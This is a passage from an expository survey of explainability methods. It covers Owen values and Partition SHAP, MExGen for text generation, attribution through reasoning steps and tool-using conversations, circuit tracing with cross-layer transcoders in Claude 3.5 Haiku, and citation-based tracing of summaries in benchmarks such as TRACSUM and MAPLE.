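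The Owen value does the same for words that belong to groups. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, it counts only the orders in which the members of each group follow one another. Take "not" as one group and "very good" as another. Suppose that the scores in the earlier table are what the model outputs when it receives only those words, that it outputs −1.5 for "not good" and −0.2 for "not very", and that an empty text gives 0. Four orders keep "very" and "good" together:

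| Order of joining | Change from "not" | Change from "very" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −0.3 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| not, good, very | −0.3 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| very, good, not | −4.3 | +0.2 | +2.2 |
| good, very, not | −4.3 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| Owen value (average) | −2.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The group "very good" gets 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and adding the −2.3 for "not" gives −1.9. A reader can go from the sentence to the groups and from the groups to the words, and the scores add up exactly at each level. But the 0.4 doesn't reflect that the model treats "very good" by itself as strong praise. ACD would show the +2.4 and the reversal. Jin and colleagues consider this a reason to reject additive scores for phrases altogether.

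The grouping also affects the result. If the two remaining orders counted as well, the ordinary Shapley values would be −2.1, +0.1 and +0.1.

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) gives the general formula, and uses it to divide the influence of past readings among the seven days they came from. For a word $i$ in group $B_k$, with $M$ the set of all groups,

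$$
\mathrm{Owen}(i) = \sum_{R \subseteq M \setminus \{B_k\}} \; \sum_{T \subseteq B_k \setminus \{i\}} \frac{f(Q \cup T \cup \{i\}) - f(Q \cup T)}{|M|\,|B_k| \binom{|M|-1}{|R|}\binom{|B_k|-1}{|T|}} .
$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $R$ is the set of other groups that have already joined, $Q$ contains all the words in those groups, and $T$ contains the words of $i$'s own group that have already joined. In the example, each of the four terms has a weight of 1/4. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes the same calculation as two rounds of sharing, first among the groups and then within each group.

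### Dividing an image into regions

Groups can contain smaller groups, forming a tree. Partition SHAP, a method in the widely used SHAP software library, applies Owen values at every level of such a tree. According to its documentation, a group of closely related inputs gets the same total credit it would get as a single input, so that total does not depend on how the model handles unnatural combinations of inputs within the group.

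The tree also saves computation. Exact Shapley values for 50 pixels require about $2^{49}$ combinations, or 560 trillion. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) calculates that arranging the pixels in three levels, with two, five and five branches, reduces this to $2^{2+5+5} = 4{,}096$.

For trees in which every group splits in two, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, derive a simple recursion. To score a pixel $i$ in region $T$, which consists of $T_1$ (containing $i$) and $T_2$, the method averages two cases, one with the neighbouring half visible and one with it hidden:

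$$
\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac12\, \Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac12\, \Omega_i(Q,\, T_1),
$$

where $Q$ is the part of the image that is already visible. Each further level doubles both the number of regions and the number of cases for each, so a tree of depth $d$ needs about $4^d$ runs of the model. A balanced tree with $n$ pixels has a depth of $\log_2 n$, and $4^{\log_2 n} = n^2$, which agrees with the quadratic cost in SHAP's documentation. This is still far too slow for a small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which would take 2.5 billion runs.

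The software has a fixed number of runs and keeps splitting the region with the highest total score. If a region contains strong evidence for a class and equally strong evidence against it, the two cancel in the total, so the software may never split that region and the explanation can omit the evidence inside it.

SHAP splits an image by cutting rectangles in half. Rashid and colleagues build the tree from the pixels up, merging neighbouring areas of similar colour. The resulting regions tend to follow the outlines of objects, so isolating an object takes fewer cuts. Participants in a 20-person study preferred these explanations, but people may like such regions because they look like objects, and the model doesn't necessarily divide the image the same way. ACD has an advantage here because it uses the model's own scores to choose which parts to merge.

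Some data is already hierarchical, such as a nested file that records a device on a computer network. *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data* (Pevný, Lisý and colleagues, 2022) explains how a classifier labels such a file by finding the smallest branch that still produces the same classification. For a loudspeaker, the manufacturer's name can be enough. Other entries in the file may also have been sufficient.

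### From sentences down to phrases

Explaining a language model's summary of an article poses two problems. The output is text, rather than a number as with a classifier, and the article may have hundreds of phrases, each of which requires another run of the model to test. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a framework called MExGen.

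MExGen first turns the output into a number using what Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a scalarizer. If the model reveals its probabilities, the scalarizer measures how likely the model would be to write the original summary $y$, with $\ell$ tokens (words or pieces of words), after a change to the article $x$:

$$
S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).
$$

If the model returns only text, MExGen has it write a new summary and measures how similar it is to the original, for example with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context.

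It then scores the sentences. The simplest way is to remove each sentence $s$ in turn and measure the drop:

$$
\xi_s = S(x) - S(x \text{ without } s).
$$

This fails if the article gives the same fact twice, because removing either sentence leaves the other in place and both get a score near zero. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore also use two methods that remove several units at once. L-SHAP removes a sentence along with sets of its near neighbours and averages the effect:

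$$
\xi_s = \sum_{A} \frac{S(x^{(A)}) - S(x^{(A \cup \{s\})})}{Z_{|A|}},
$$

where $x^{(A)}$ is the article without the units in $A$, the sum covers small sets of neighbours, and $Z_{|A|}$ is the number of sets of that size. C-LIME removes random sets of up to three units from anywhere in the text and fits a weighted linear model to the results:

$$
\xi = \arg\min_w \sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi(z^{(j)}) \left( w^{\top} z^{(j)} - S(x^{(j)}) \right)^2 .
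$$

For the $j$th altered article, $z^{(j)}$ has a 1 for each unit still present and a 0 for each removed unit, and $\pi$ sets how much that article counts. The fitted weights are the attribution scores. L-SHAP would detect a repeated fact only if the two sentences were close together, while C-LIME could detect it anywhere in the article if it happened to remove both.

Finally, MExGen picks the sentences with the largest scores, positive or negative, and splits only those into phrases or words. In the summarisation experiments, it split at most three sentences. Users can also choose the sentences themselves or stop at the first level.

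All three scoring methods need model runs in proportion to the number of units. In the experiments, C-LIME used ten runs per unit. At that rate, for an article of 30 sentences with six phrases each, the first round takes 300 runs. Splitting three sentences leaves 27 whole sentences and 18 phrases, so the second round takes 450, for a total of 750. Scoring all 180 phrases from the start would take 1,800. However, splitting only some sentences risks missing a decisive phrase inside a low-scoring one.

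### Perturbation curves

To test whether such scores are faithful, researchers commonly use perturbation curves. They rank the units by score, remove the top one, then the top two, and so on, and plot how far the output moves from the original. If the scores are right, the first few removals should have a large effect. Monteiro Paes and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it up to the point where 20% of the text is gone, so higher is better:

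| Task and model | C-LIME | Removing one unit at a time | Partition SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beat Partition SHAP every time, although Partition SHAP had at least as many model runs. The margin was large only for DistilBart, where even removing one unit at a time did nearly as well as C-LIME.

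Perturbation curves can be misleading because the altered inputs may be unlike anything the model learned from. Suppose the first sentence of an article introduces a scientist by name, and the rest refers to her as "she". Deleting that sentence removes a fact and also makes the article confusing. Either change could alter the summary, and the curve cannot separate the two effects. Images have the same problem, since few training photographs have greyed-out regions.

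One remedy is to replace the missing words with plausible ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this with BERT and found no measurable benefit over leaving a gap. Jin and colleagues got much better scores from sampled words than from blanks, but they replaced the words around a phrase and measured agreement with people. Replacement can also fail because a good language model may infer the missing fact from context and put it back.

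Perturbation curves also give an advantage to methods that score sentences by removing them, because the test removes sentences too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that explanations generally did best when the test used the same scalarizer as the explanation.

In a further comparison, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company judged explanations of news summaries. For level of detail, 56.2% preferred a mixture of sentences and phrases and 43.8% preferred sentences alone, which was not a significant difference. More than half thought the BERTScore version explained the model better, and about a third chose the version based on the model's probabilities, although the probability version had done well on all the automated curves. The participants could not see what the model had used, so they were judging which highlights looked right, and they did not have to use the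 highlights to make a decision.

### Tracing an answer through the model's own text

MExGen attributes an output directly to the input. But when a language model reasons in writing before it answers, the answer may depend mainly on sentences the model wrote itself. Suppose the prompt reads "A shop has 3 boxes. Each box holds 4 pens. The shop sells 2 pens. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". The 12 in the last line comes from the line before it, so a method that measures only direct influence from the prompt might credit just the sentence about selling 2 pens.

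Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, fix this by linking every generated sentence to everything before it. They take raw scores from an existing attribution method, replace negative scores with 0, and scale the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. Suppose the last line gets 0.8 of its influence from "3 × 4 = 12" and 0.2 from the third sentence, about selling pens. "3 × 4 = 12" in turn gets 0.5 from each of the first two sentences. For simplicity, the question itself gets 0. Multiplying along the paths gives each of the first two sentences $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, and the third stays at 0.2.

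For a longer text, let $A_{ij}$ be the share of sentence $i$'s influence that comes directly from sentence $j$. The total influence along all paths is

$$
Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.
$$

The series ends because each sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested the method on school maths problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted as a distraction. They measured the share of the real problem's sentences that received a fair portion of the credit. The graph scored higher than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered four models and five ways of computing the raw scores. Its average improvement across all 20 was 40%, but its best score was 0.635 out of 1. The test depends on the assumption that a model needs every original sentence, and its distractions were unusually easy to recognise. The graph also did better than direct attribution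 in all 40 deletion tests on these problems, which work like perturbation curves. Those tests remove only sentences of the prompt, so they do not check the links between generated sentences.

Two of the method's assumptions limit its use as a trace. First, it drops negative scores, which removes evidence against the answer. Walker and Ewetz do this because passing negative values through the graph made the totals unstable. Second, it scales the scores so that they always total 100% across the text. If a model answered from memory and ignored the documents in its prompt, the graph would still assign all the credit to the prompt.

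*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measures the influence of each reasoning step on every later one. The method removes one step at a time and runs the model over the remaining text, which gives the new probability of all later steps in a single pass. With $S$ units in the prompt and $T$ in the output, this takes $S + T$ passes, far fewer than the number of pairs. A linear model then assigns a score to each pair. These scores beat those of the closest earlier method on perturbation curves in all but one of 20 combinations of models and tasks.

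Wei and colleagues also asked language models to rank the steps by importance. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the area under the curve was 231 with their method and 107 at best when the model ranked its own steps. Asking a model which steps mattered is a poor substitute for measuring their importance, at least for models of this size.

The method keeps the later text fixed, so it measures how much less likely that exact text becomes, not what the model would have written instead. Without the line "3 × 4 = 12", a model might recompute the product and reach the same answer. Checking this would require regenerating the reasoning many times, which takes much more computation. The scores also cover only written steps, not the features inside the model, which a separate line of research represents as graphs.

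### Long conversations with tools

An answer can be much further from its source when a model acts as an agent, using software tools over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline assistant that tells a customer their travel insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution points to the previous turn, which only confirms that the booking has been cancelled. The answer is actually based on much earlier turns, where the customer said they were ill and the assistant looked up a booking record.

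Tokengeist finds the three earlier turns with the most influence on a claim, then repeats the search from each of them. It stops at anything the user wrote. From a tool's result, it follows the recorded link to the assistant's request that called the tool, then continues with estimated links. With a limit of eight steps, this could take on the order of $3^8 = 6{,}561$ searches, but the program doesn't search from the same turn twice, so a conversation of 27 turns needs at most 27.

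Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,592 claims from customer-service and similar conversations. On the longer conversations, ordinary attribution found 18% of the original sources on average and Tokengeist found 87%. For claims with several sources, which were the hardest, the score for recovering the correct links rose from 23% to 52%.

These results may be better evidence of support than of faithfulness. Language models produced the reference answers by working out where each claim should have come from, and people checked only a sample. A version of Tokengeist that only compared the meanings of turns, without looking inside any model, still found 76.5% of the sources in the longer conversations, although it was poor at recovering the links between them. GPT-4.1 wrote those conversations, but the main test used much smaller models to trace them. Tang and colleagues also had the smaller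 models rewrite the assistant's turns and then trace their own text. Here too, repeating the search found far more sources. But if a company can reach its model only through an outside provider, the trace shows which turns influence a different model when it reads the same conversation.

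## Tracing a language model's answer through its internal features

Attribution to text can show that the word "Dallas" influenced the answer "Austin", but not whether the model first identified the state as Texas, because that step need not appear in the text. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for finding such steps inside the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model got from one prompt to the next word of its output.

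### Replacing neurons with features

A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between word positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because they typically respond to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons.

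Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the MLPs do with units that are easier to interpret, called features. The features at layer $\ell$ read the model's internal state $x^\ell$, and their activations $a^\ell$ contribute to the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y$ at that layer and every later one:

$$
a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad
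\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.
$$

JumpReLU keeps a value that exceeds a threshold and sets anything lower to 0. Training penalises the difference between $\hat y$ and the real MLP output. It also penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token. Unlike the concepts in a concept bottleneck, these features have no names until someone works out what they respond to.

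Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time, on prompts that the original got right without being very confident. This is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues add "error nodes", which supply the difference between the MLPs' outputs and the transcoder's. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected replacement exactly reproduces the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

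### From millions of links to a diagram

With attention fixed, the links between features become simple sums. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to a later feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the link between them is

$$
A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},
$$

and all the links into $t$ add up to its input. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets 1.5 from a Texas feature, 0.8 from a feature for naming capitals, 0.3 from an error node and −0.2 from everything else. Its input is 2.4. If its threshold is 1, its activation is also 2.4. Without the Texas feature the input would be 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall to 0. As with the patch contributions in an additive slide model, subtracting a link does not always predict what would happen without it.

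These are recorded links for the replacement model, which computes each feature from exactly these inputs, but only estimated links for Claude.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output along all paths, using the same kind of series that Walker and Ewetz used for sentences, and remove the weakest nodes and links. Their default settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. For one prompt, they tried several settings and measured completeness, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph still accounts for:

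| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The last step is to group features that do the same job into a "supernode". When the 18-layer model abbreviated "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three features as one.

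### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". This answer is the top level of the explanation. The level below is a diagram of supernodes, which are groups of features. In the diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both activate "say Austin", which promotes the word "Austin" in the output.

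A reader who opens the "Texas" node finds several individual features, one of which responds to text about law and government in Texas. Opening that feature shows passages from public collections of text, highlighted where the feature was active, and a list of words that it promotes or suppresses. The feature's legal meaning is irrelevant to the question about Dallas, so the reader has to recognise that only its connection to Texas matters.

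xPath's bottom level is the patient's own slide, where a pathologist can check whether a finding is true. The passages at the bottom of an attribution graph come from unrelated documents. They help a reader check whether "Texas" is a good label for the feature, but they are not evidence that the capital is Austin.

The graph also contains direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps here but also uses a shortcut.

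### Suppressing and swapping features

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude uses the steps in the graph by inhibiting groups of features in the original model. They set the features in a group to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

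They then repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still named Dallas, so this is strong evidence that the answer depends on an internal representation of the state. Some other swaps, where the new features did not represent a US state, worked only with a stronger intervention.

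The procedure guarantees some of the agreement with the graph. Because a feature can affect many layers, Lindsey and colleagues hold part of the network at altered values up to a chosen layer and let it run normally after that. Direct effects on features before that layer will always match the graph, so they rely mostly on changes in the model's output. This test is still fairly coarse, since they usually change whole groups of features at once and choose the layer that gives the largest effect.

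In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the two responded similarly one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers. A link between nearby layers is therefore more trustworthy than a chain that runs through most of the network.

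### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that this is hard to quantify, and that even in successful cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error nodes are one reason, because nobody can interpret them. They show that something is missing and how much it matters, which most explanations don't do. In one example from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error nodes. In another example, Claude refused a scrambled-spelling request for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

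The graphs also take attention patterns as given. In one example, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Claude answered "B" because a feature marked the words after "(B)" as relevant, but it didn't show how Claude identified 1945 as the right year. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features.

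Inactive features can matter too. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default until features for a familiar name suppress them. To explain why Claude invented an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the standard graph contains only active features.

People add further errors when they group and label what remains. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that was active on all of twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during". They found none, because the transcoder had split the concept into narrower features, which someone then has to put back together. They tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but none was good enough. Labels are hard to get right even in arithmetic. From the text examples alone, the researchers thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending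 in 6 to one ending in 9. They discovered the mistake by testing the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, but a feature for a concept like "Texas" can't be tested exhaustively.

### Automatic groups and labels

A trained researcher takes one to two hours to work out the overall picture in one graph, and longer to validate it. In 2026, several teams tried to automate the grouping and labelling.

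Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by what they do in the graph. For each neuron, the software measures which words of the prompt drive it and which possible answers it promotes. It then compares two neurons on both measures and combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean. If two neurons respond to nearly the same words (0.9) but promote quite different answers (0.1), their combined similarity is

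$$
\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.18,
$$

whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5 and might put them in the same group. A language model writes a label for each group, and another model tests the label by using it to predict when the group is active or which answers it promotes.

An expert's labels for eight groups that people had already assembled from a Dallas graph scored an average of 0.779 for inputs and 0.648 for outputs, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The language model's labels averaged 0.774 and 0.812. The comparison gives the language model an advantage, because Arora and colleagues kept the best of its 20 attempts at each label.

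They also ran the whole process on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the first word of a capital's name made the model answer "Texas". Most groups had little effect on their own. The only choice they still had to make by hand was the number of groups.

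*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler approach. GPT-5 mini describes each feature and then sorts the descriptions into groups, at a cost of about 5 to 60 cents per graph. The paper tests this method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using a small open model, Gemma-2-2B. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed features for the state or country that were in the graph, and in the third, the graph had no such features. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

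The 97% is not comparable to Lindsey and colleagues' quarter, because Patel and colleagues already knew which step to look for. On arithmetic, their labels were too coarse to capture the structure found in earlier work. When they annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, a language model picked ten for human review, and two were interesting. In one, the model being traced completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were already active, although the prompt had not mentioned water, and the model then wrote "of the Flathead River".

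*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, which Patel and colleagues describe as related work, groups features by how they respond to a set of similar prompts.

### Doubts about the features themselves

A good label for a feature is of little use if the feature does not correspond to anything in the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders for open models and found that many of their features were copies of single neurons. These copies accounted for more than half of all feature activity in the later layers of most of the models.

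The remaining features were much less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In the largest pair, only some 22,000 of the roughly one million features in each transcoder had a close match in the other. They also compared how each transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, one transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron-like features alone scored just as well, while all its other features together scored about 0.05.

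A node can therefore have a clear label and convincing text examples, yet disappear if someone retrains the transcoder. Drilling down into the node would not reveal this. The finding may not fully apply to Anthropic's graphs, because Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly studied transcoders that each cover a single layer. They made only a preliminary check of two small cross-layer transcoders, which suggested that the cross-layer links are not faithful to the original model.

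One alternative is to build the graph from the model's own neurons, which doesn't require training a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a model reduced to its most active neurons, after a small correction, predicted the original model's output better than transcoders did. Transcoders still have some advantages, such as dedicated features for about three quarters of a set of common two-word phrases, almost none of which had a dedicated neuron.

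Even a real feature can mislead a reader who relies on its text examples. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seem to represent the colour green. Both were active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, but only one changed the answer when suppressed, from "Green" to "Red". The other feature concerned the numerical codes for colours in software. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature made the model give the code for blue.

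The lookalike features differed in which later features they connected to. Goel, Kauvar and Turner collected ten sets of such lookalikes and had Claude Opus 4.7 guess which feature in each set would change the answer. They scored its rankings from 0 (the right feature always first) to 1 (always last), so random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 with text examples alone and 0.355 with the later connections and the words each feature promotes. They chose these sets to be difficult, so most features are probably easier to tell apart.

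The usual quality scores do not show whether a graph is faithful. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness of 0.95, but this measures how little of the graph depends on error nodes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that two mechanisms can produce the same outputs in every test, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. It therefore treats a graph as a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the original model, and argues that this standard is valid but does not scale.

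### Larger models and human readers

Training a replacement is feasible for small models. CLT-Forge trained one for a 1-billion-parameter model in 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Researchers have also extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that accepts images, but human experts still derive the final diagram. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators, where one graph can have about 10,000 nodes. DifFRACT merges all the positions of the same feature, so the reader first sees which features matter, but not where they appear.

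Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs when it assessed the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Long outputs are still a problem because each graph explains only one token. According to the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Der, Kamath and Thompson tried averaging the model's internal state over a whole turn before extracting features. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that contains no 9, the strongest ordinary features concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Researchers could use averaged features as an overview to choose where to build a graph.

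Some uses of these graphs don't require a person to read them. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) finds that correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected graphs, then trains a classifier to predict from a graph's shape whether an answer is faithful.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends testing graphs meant for human readers by asking people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the graph. It warns that such studies are expensive and that the results can depend on the participants' expertise. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a test of this kind, but on explanations that models write about themselves.

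Attribution graphs do not seem to have had such a test. Patel and colleagues scored their groups with language models, Shabalin and Piotrowski ran no systematic human evaluation, and Ameisen and colleagues left readers to judge whether the groupings make sense. The Dallas graph shows why the result of such a test is hard to guess. Its two-step path should also work for a small Texas town if the model knows which state the town is in, but the shortcut from "Dallas" would not. To predict the model's answer about the town, a reader would have to judge how much the model relies on each route.

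## From a written summary back to its source sentences

A reader can usually check a written summary by finding the source sentence that supports each statement, without needing to know which features were active inside the model. Software can link the statements to their source sentences before, while, or after the model writes the summary.

When links are set up before the summary is written, software selects the relevant facts and the model writes only from those. *EHRSummarizer* (Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for patient charts that retrieves selected records, such as diagnoses, lab results and allergies, and tells the model to summarise nothing else. The paper also proposes a status label for each type of record. With these labels, a summary could distinguish a patient with no recorded allergies from one whose hospital software doesn't share allergy records,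 which would expose one kind of omission. The design comes from several companies, which have not evaluated it. It records what the model received but not which record a particular statement came from, and links for single statements are only a proposal.

A model that cites while it writes produces cited links, which have the weaknesses that Wallat and colleagues found. In the remaining approach, a program searches the source for a passage that matches each statement in the finished text. A match can show that the passage supports the statement, but it can't show faithfulness, meaning that the model relied on that passage when it wrote the statement.

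### Splitting a sentence into claims

One sentence can contain several facts, and a source may support only some of them. Evaluators therefore have a language model split the sentence into single-fact claims. They then run an entailment check, which tests whether a passage implies a claim.

Suppose a report on a drug trial contains these sentences:

1. We randomly assigned 240 adults with melanoma to the drug or a placebo.
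2. After two years, 71% of the drug group and 58% of the placebo group had not relapsed.
3. Fatigue was the most common side effect.
4. Six patients stopped treatment because of liver damage.

A model writes "In 240 adults with melanoma, the drug raised the share without a relapse after two years from 58% to 71%", and cites sentences 2 and 4. The check gives these results:

| Claim | Does sentence 2 imply it? | Does sentence 4 imply it? |
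|---|---|---|
| The trial included 240 adults with melanoma | No | No |
| 58% of the placebo group had not relapsed after two years | Yes | No |
| 71% of the drug group had not relapsed after two years | Yes | No |

The first claim is true, but the model didn't cite sentence 1, which supports it. The split also dropped the word "raised", which implies that the drug caused the difference. An entailment check cannot find a mistake in a claim that the splitting model left out.

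The automatic checker makes mistakes too, and people don't always agree with it. In one example from *TRACSUM* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a system claimed that 533 patients received nivolumab plus ipilimumab, two cancer drugs. The reference summary mentioned 533 patients but neither drug. The checker, a model called TRUE, rejected the claim, while a person accepted it because the number matched. TRUE seems to have been right, since the reference doesn't imply that anyone received those drugs. In another case, TRUE was too strict and did not recognise that "27 to radiation therapy" implies 27 people in the "RT group", although GPT-4o did. On summaries of ten abstracts, TRUE's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.61 with a person's, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o's.

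### Citation precision and recall

Let $C$ be the sentences an expert cited, $C'$ the sentences the system cited, and $L'$ the claims in the system's summary. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, define three measures:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{citation recall} &= \frac{|C \cap C'|}{|C|},\\
\text{citation precision} &= \frac{|\{c \in C' : c \text{ implies some claim in } L'\}|}{|C'|},\\
\text{backed claims} &= \frac{|\{l \in L' : \text{some sentence in } C' \text{ implies } l\}|}{|L'|}.
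\end{aligned}
$$

If an expert had cited sentences 1 and 2 of the drug report, the model's citation recall would be 1/2, because it found only sentence 2. Its precision would also be 1/2, because sentence 4 supports nothing in the summary. Two of its three claims would be backed.

TRACSUM defines precision more strictly. A citation counts only if it supports the summary and appears in the reference, so a system loses points for citing a different sentence that supports the summary equally well. TRACSUM has 500 abstracts of melanoma trials and MAPLE has 152. In both benchmarks, the system writes a short summary of one topic at a time, such as side effects.

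| Measure | TRACSUM, eight general models | MAPLE, eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 59.5–78.2% | 85.9–93.0% |
| Citation precision | 48.4–68.4% | 82.6–91.1% |
| Backed claims | Not measured | 83.0–88.8% |

The models in MAPLE are mostly newer, but the looser definition of precision probably also contributes to the higher scores. The task is also fairly easy. The average MAPLE abstract has fewer than 14 sentences, and even a model with 4 billion parameters backed 83.8% of its claims. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would cite a patient's chart of several hundred pages.

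TRACSUM also compares the three points at which a system can create its links, using trained versions of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In the results below, claim recall is the share of the reference summary's claims that the system's summary covers, and claim precision is the share of the system's claims that the reference summary implies.

| Order of work | Claim recall | Claim precision | Citation recall | Citation precision |
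|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select sentences, then write from them alone | 67.1% | 68.4% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Select sentences, then write with the whole abstract in view | 79.8% | 67.2% | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Write and cite together | 80.1% | 64.1% | 72.6% | 71.2% |
| Write, then search for sources | 81.2% | 58.1% | 62.2% | 66.4% |

Selecting sentences first gave the best citations, but a model that saw only those sentences left out more of the content. Showing the model the whole abstract recovered most of the missing content and barely affected the citation scores. Chu and colleagues suggest that the rest of the abstract helps because it explains abbreviations and technical terms. But access to the whole abstract weakens the trace, because the model can take a fact from a sentence that the system never selected.

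### True claims without a trace

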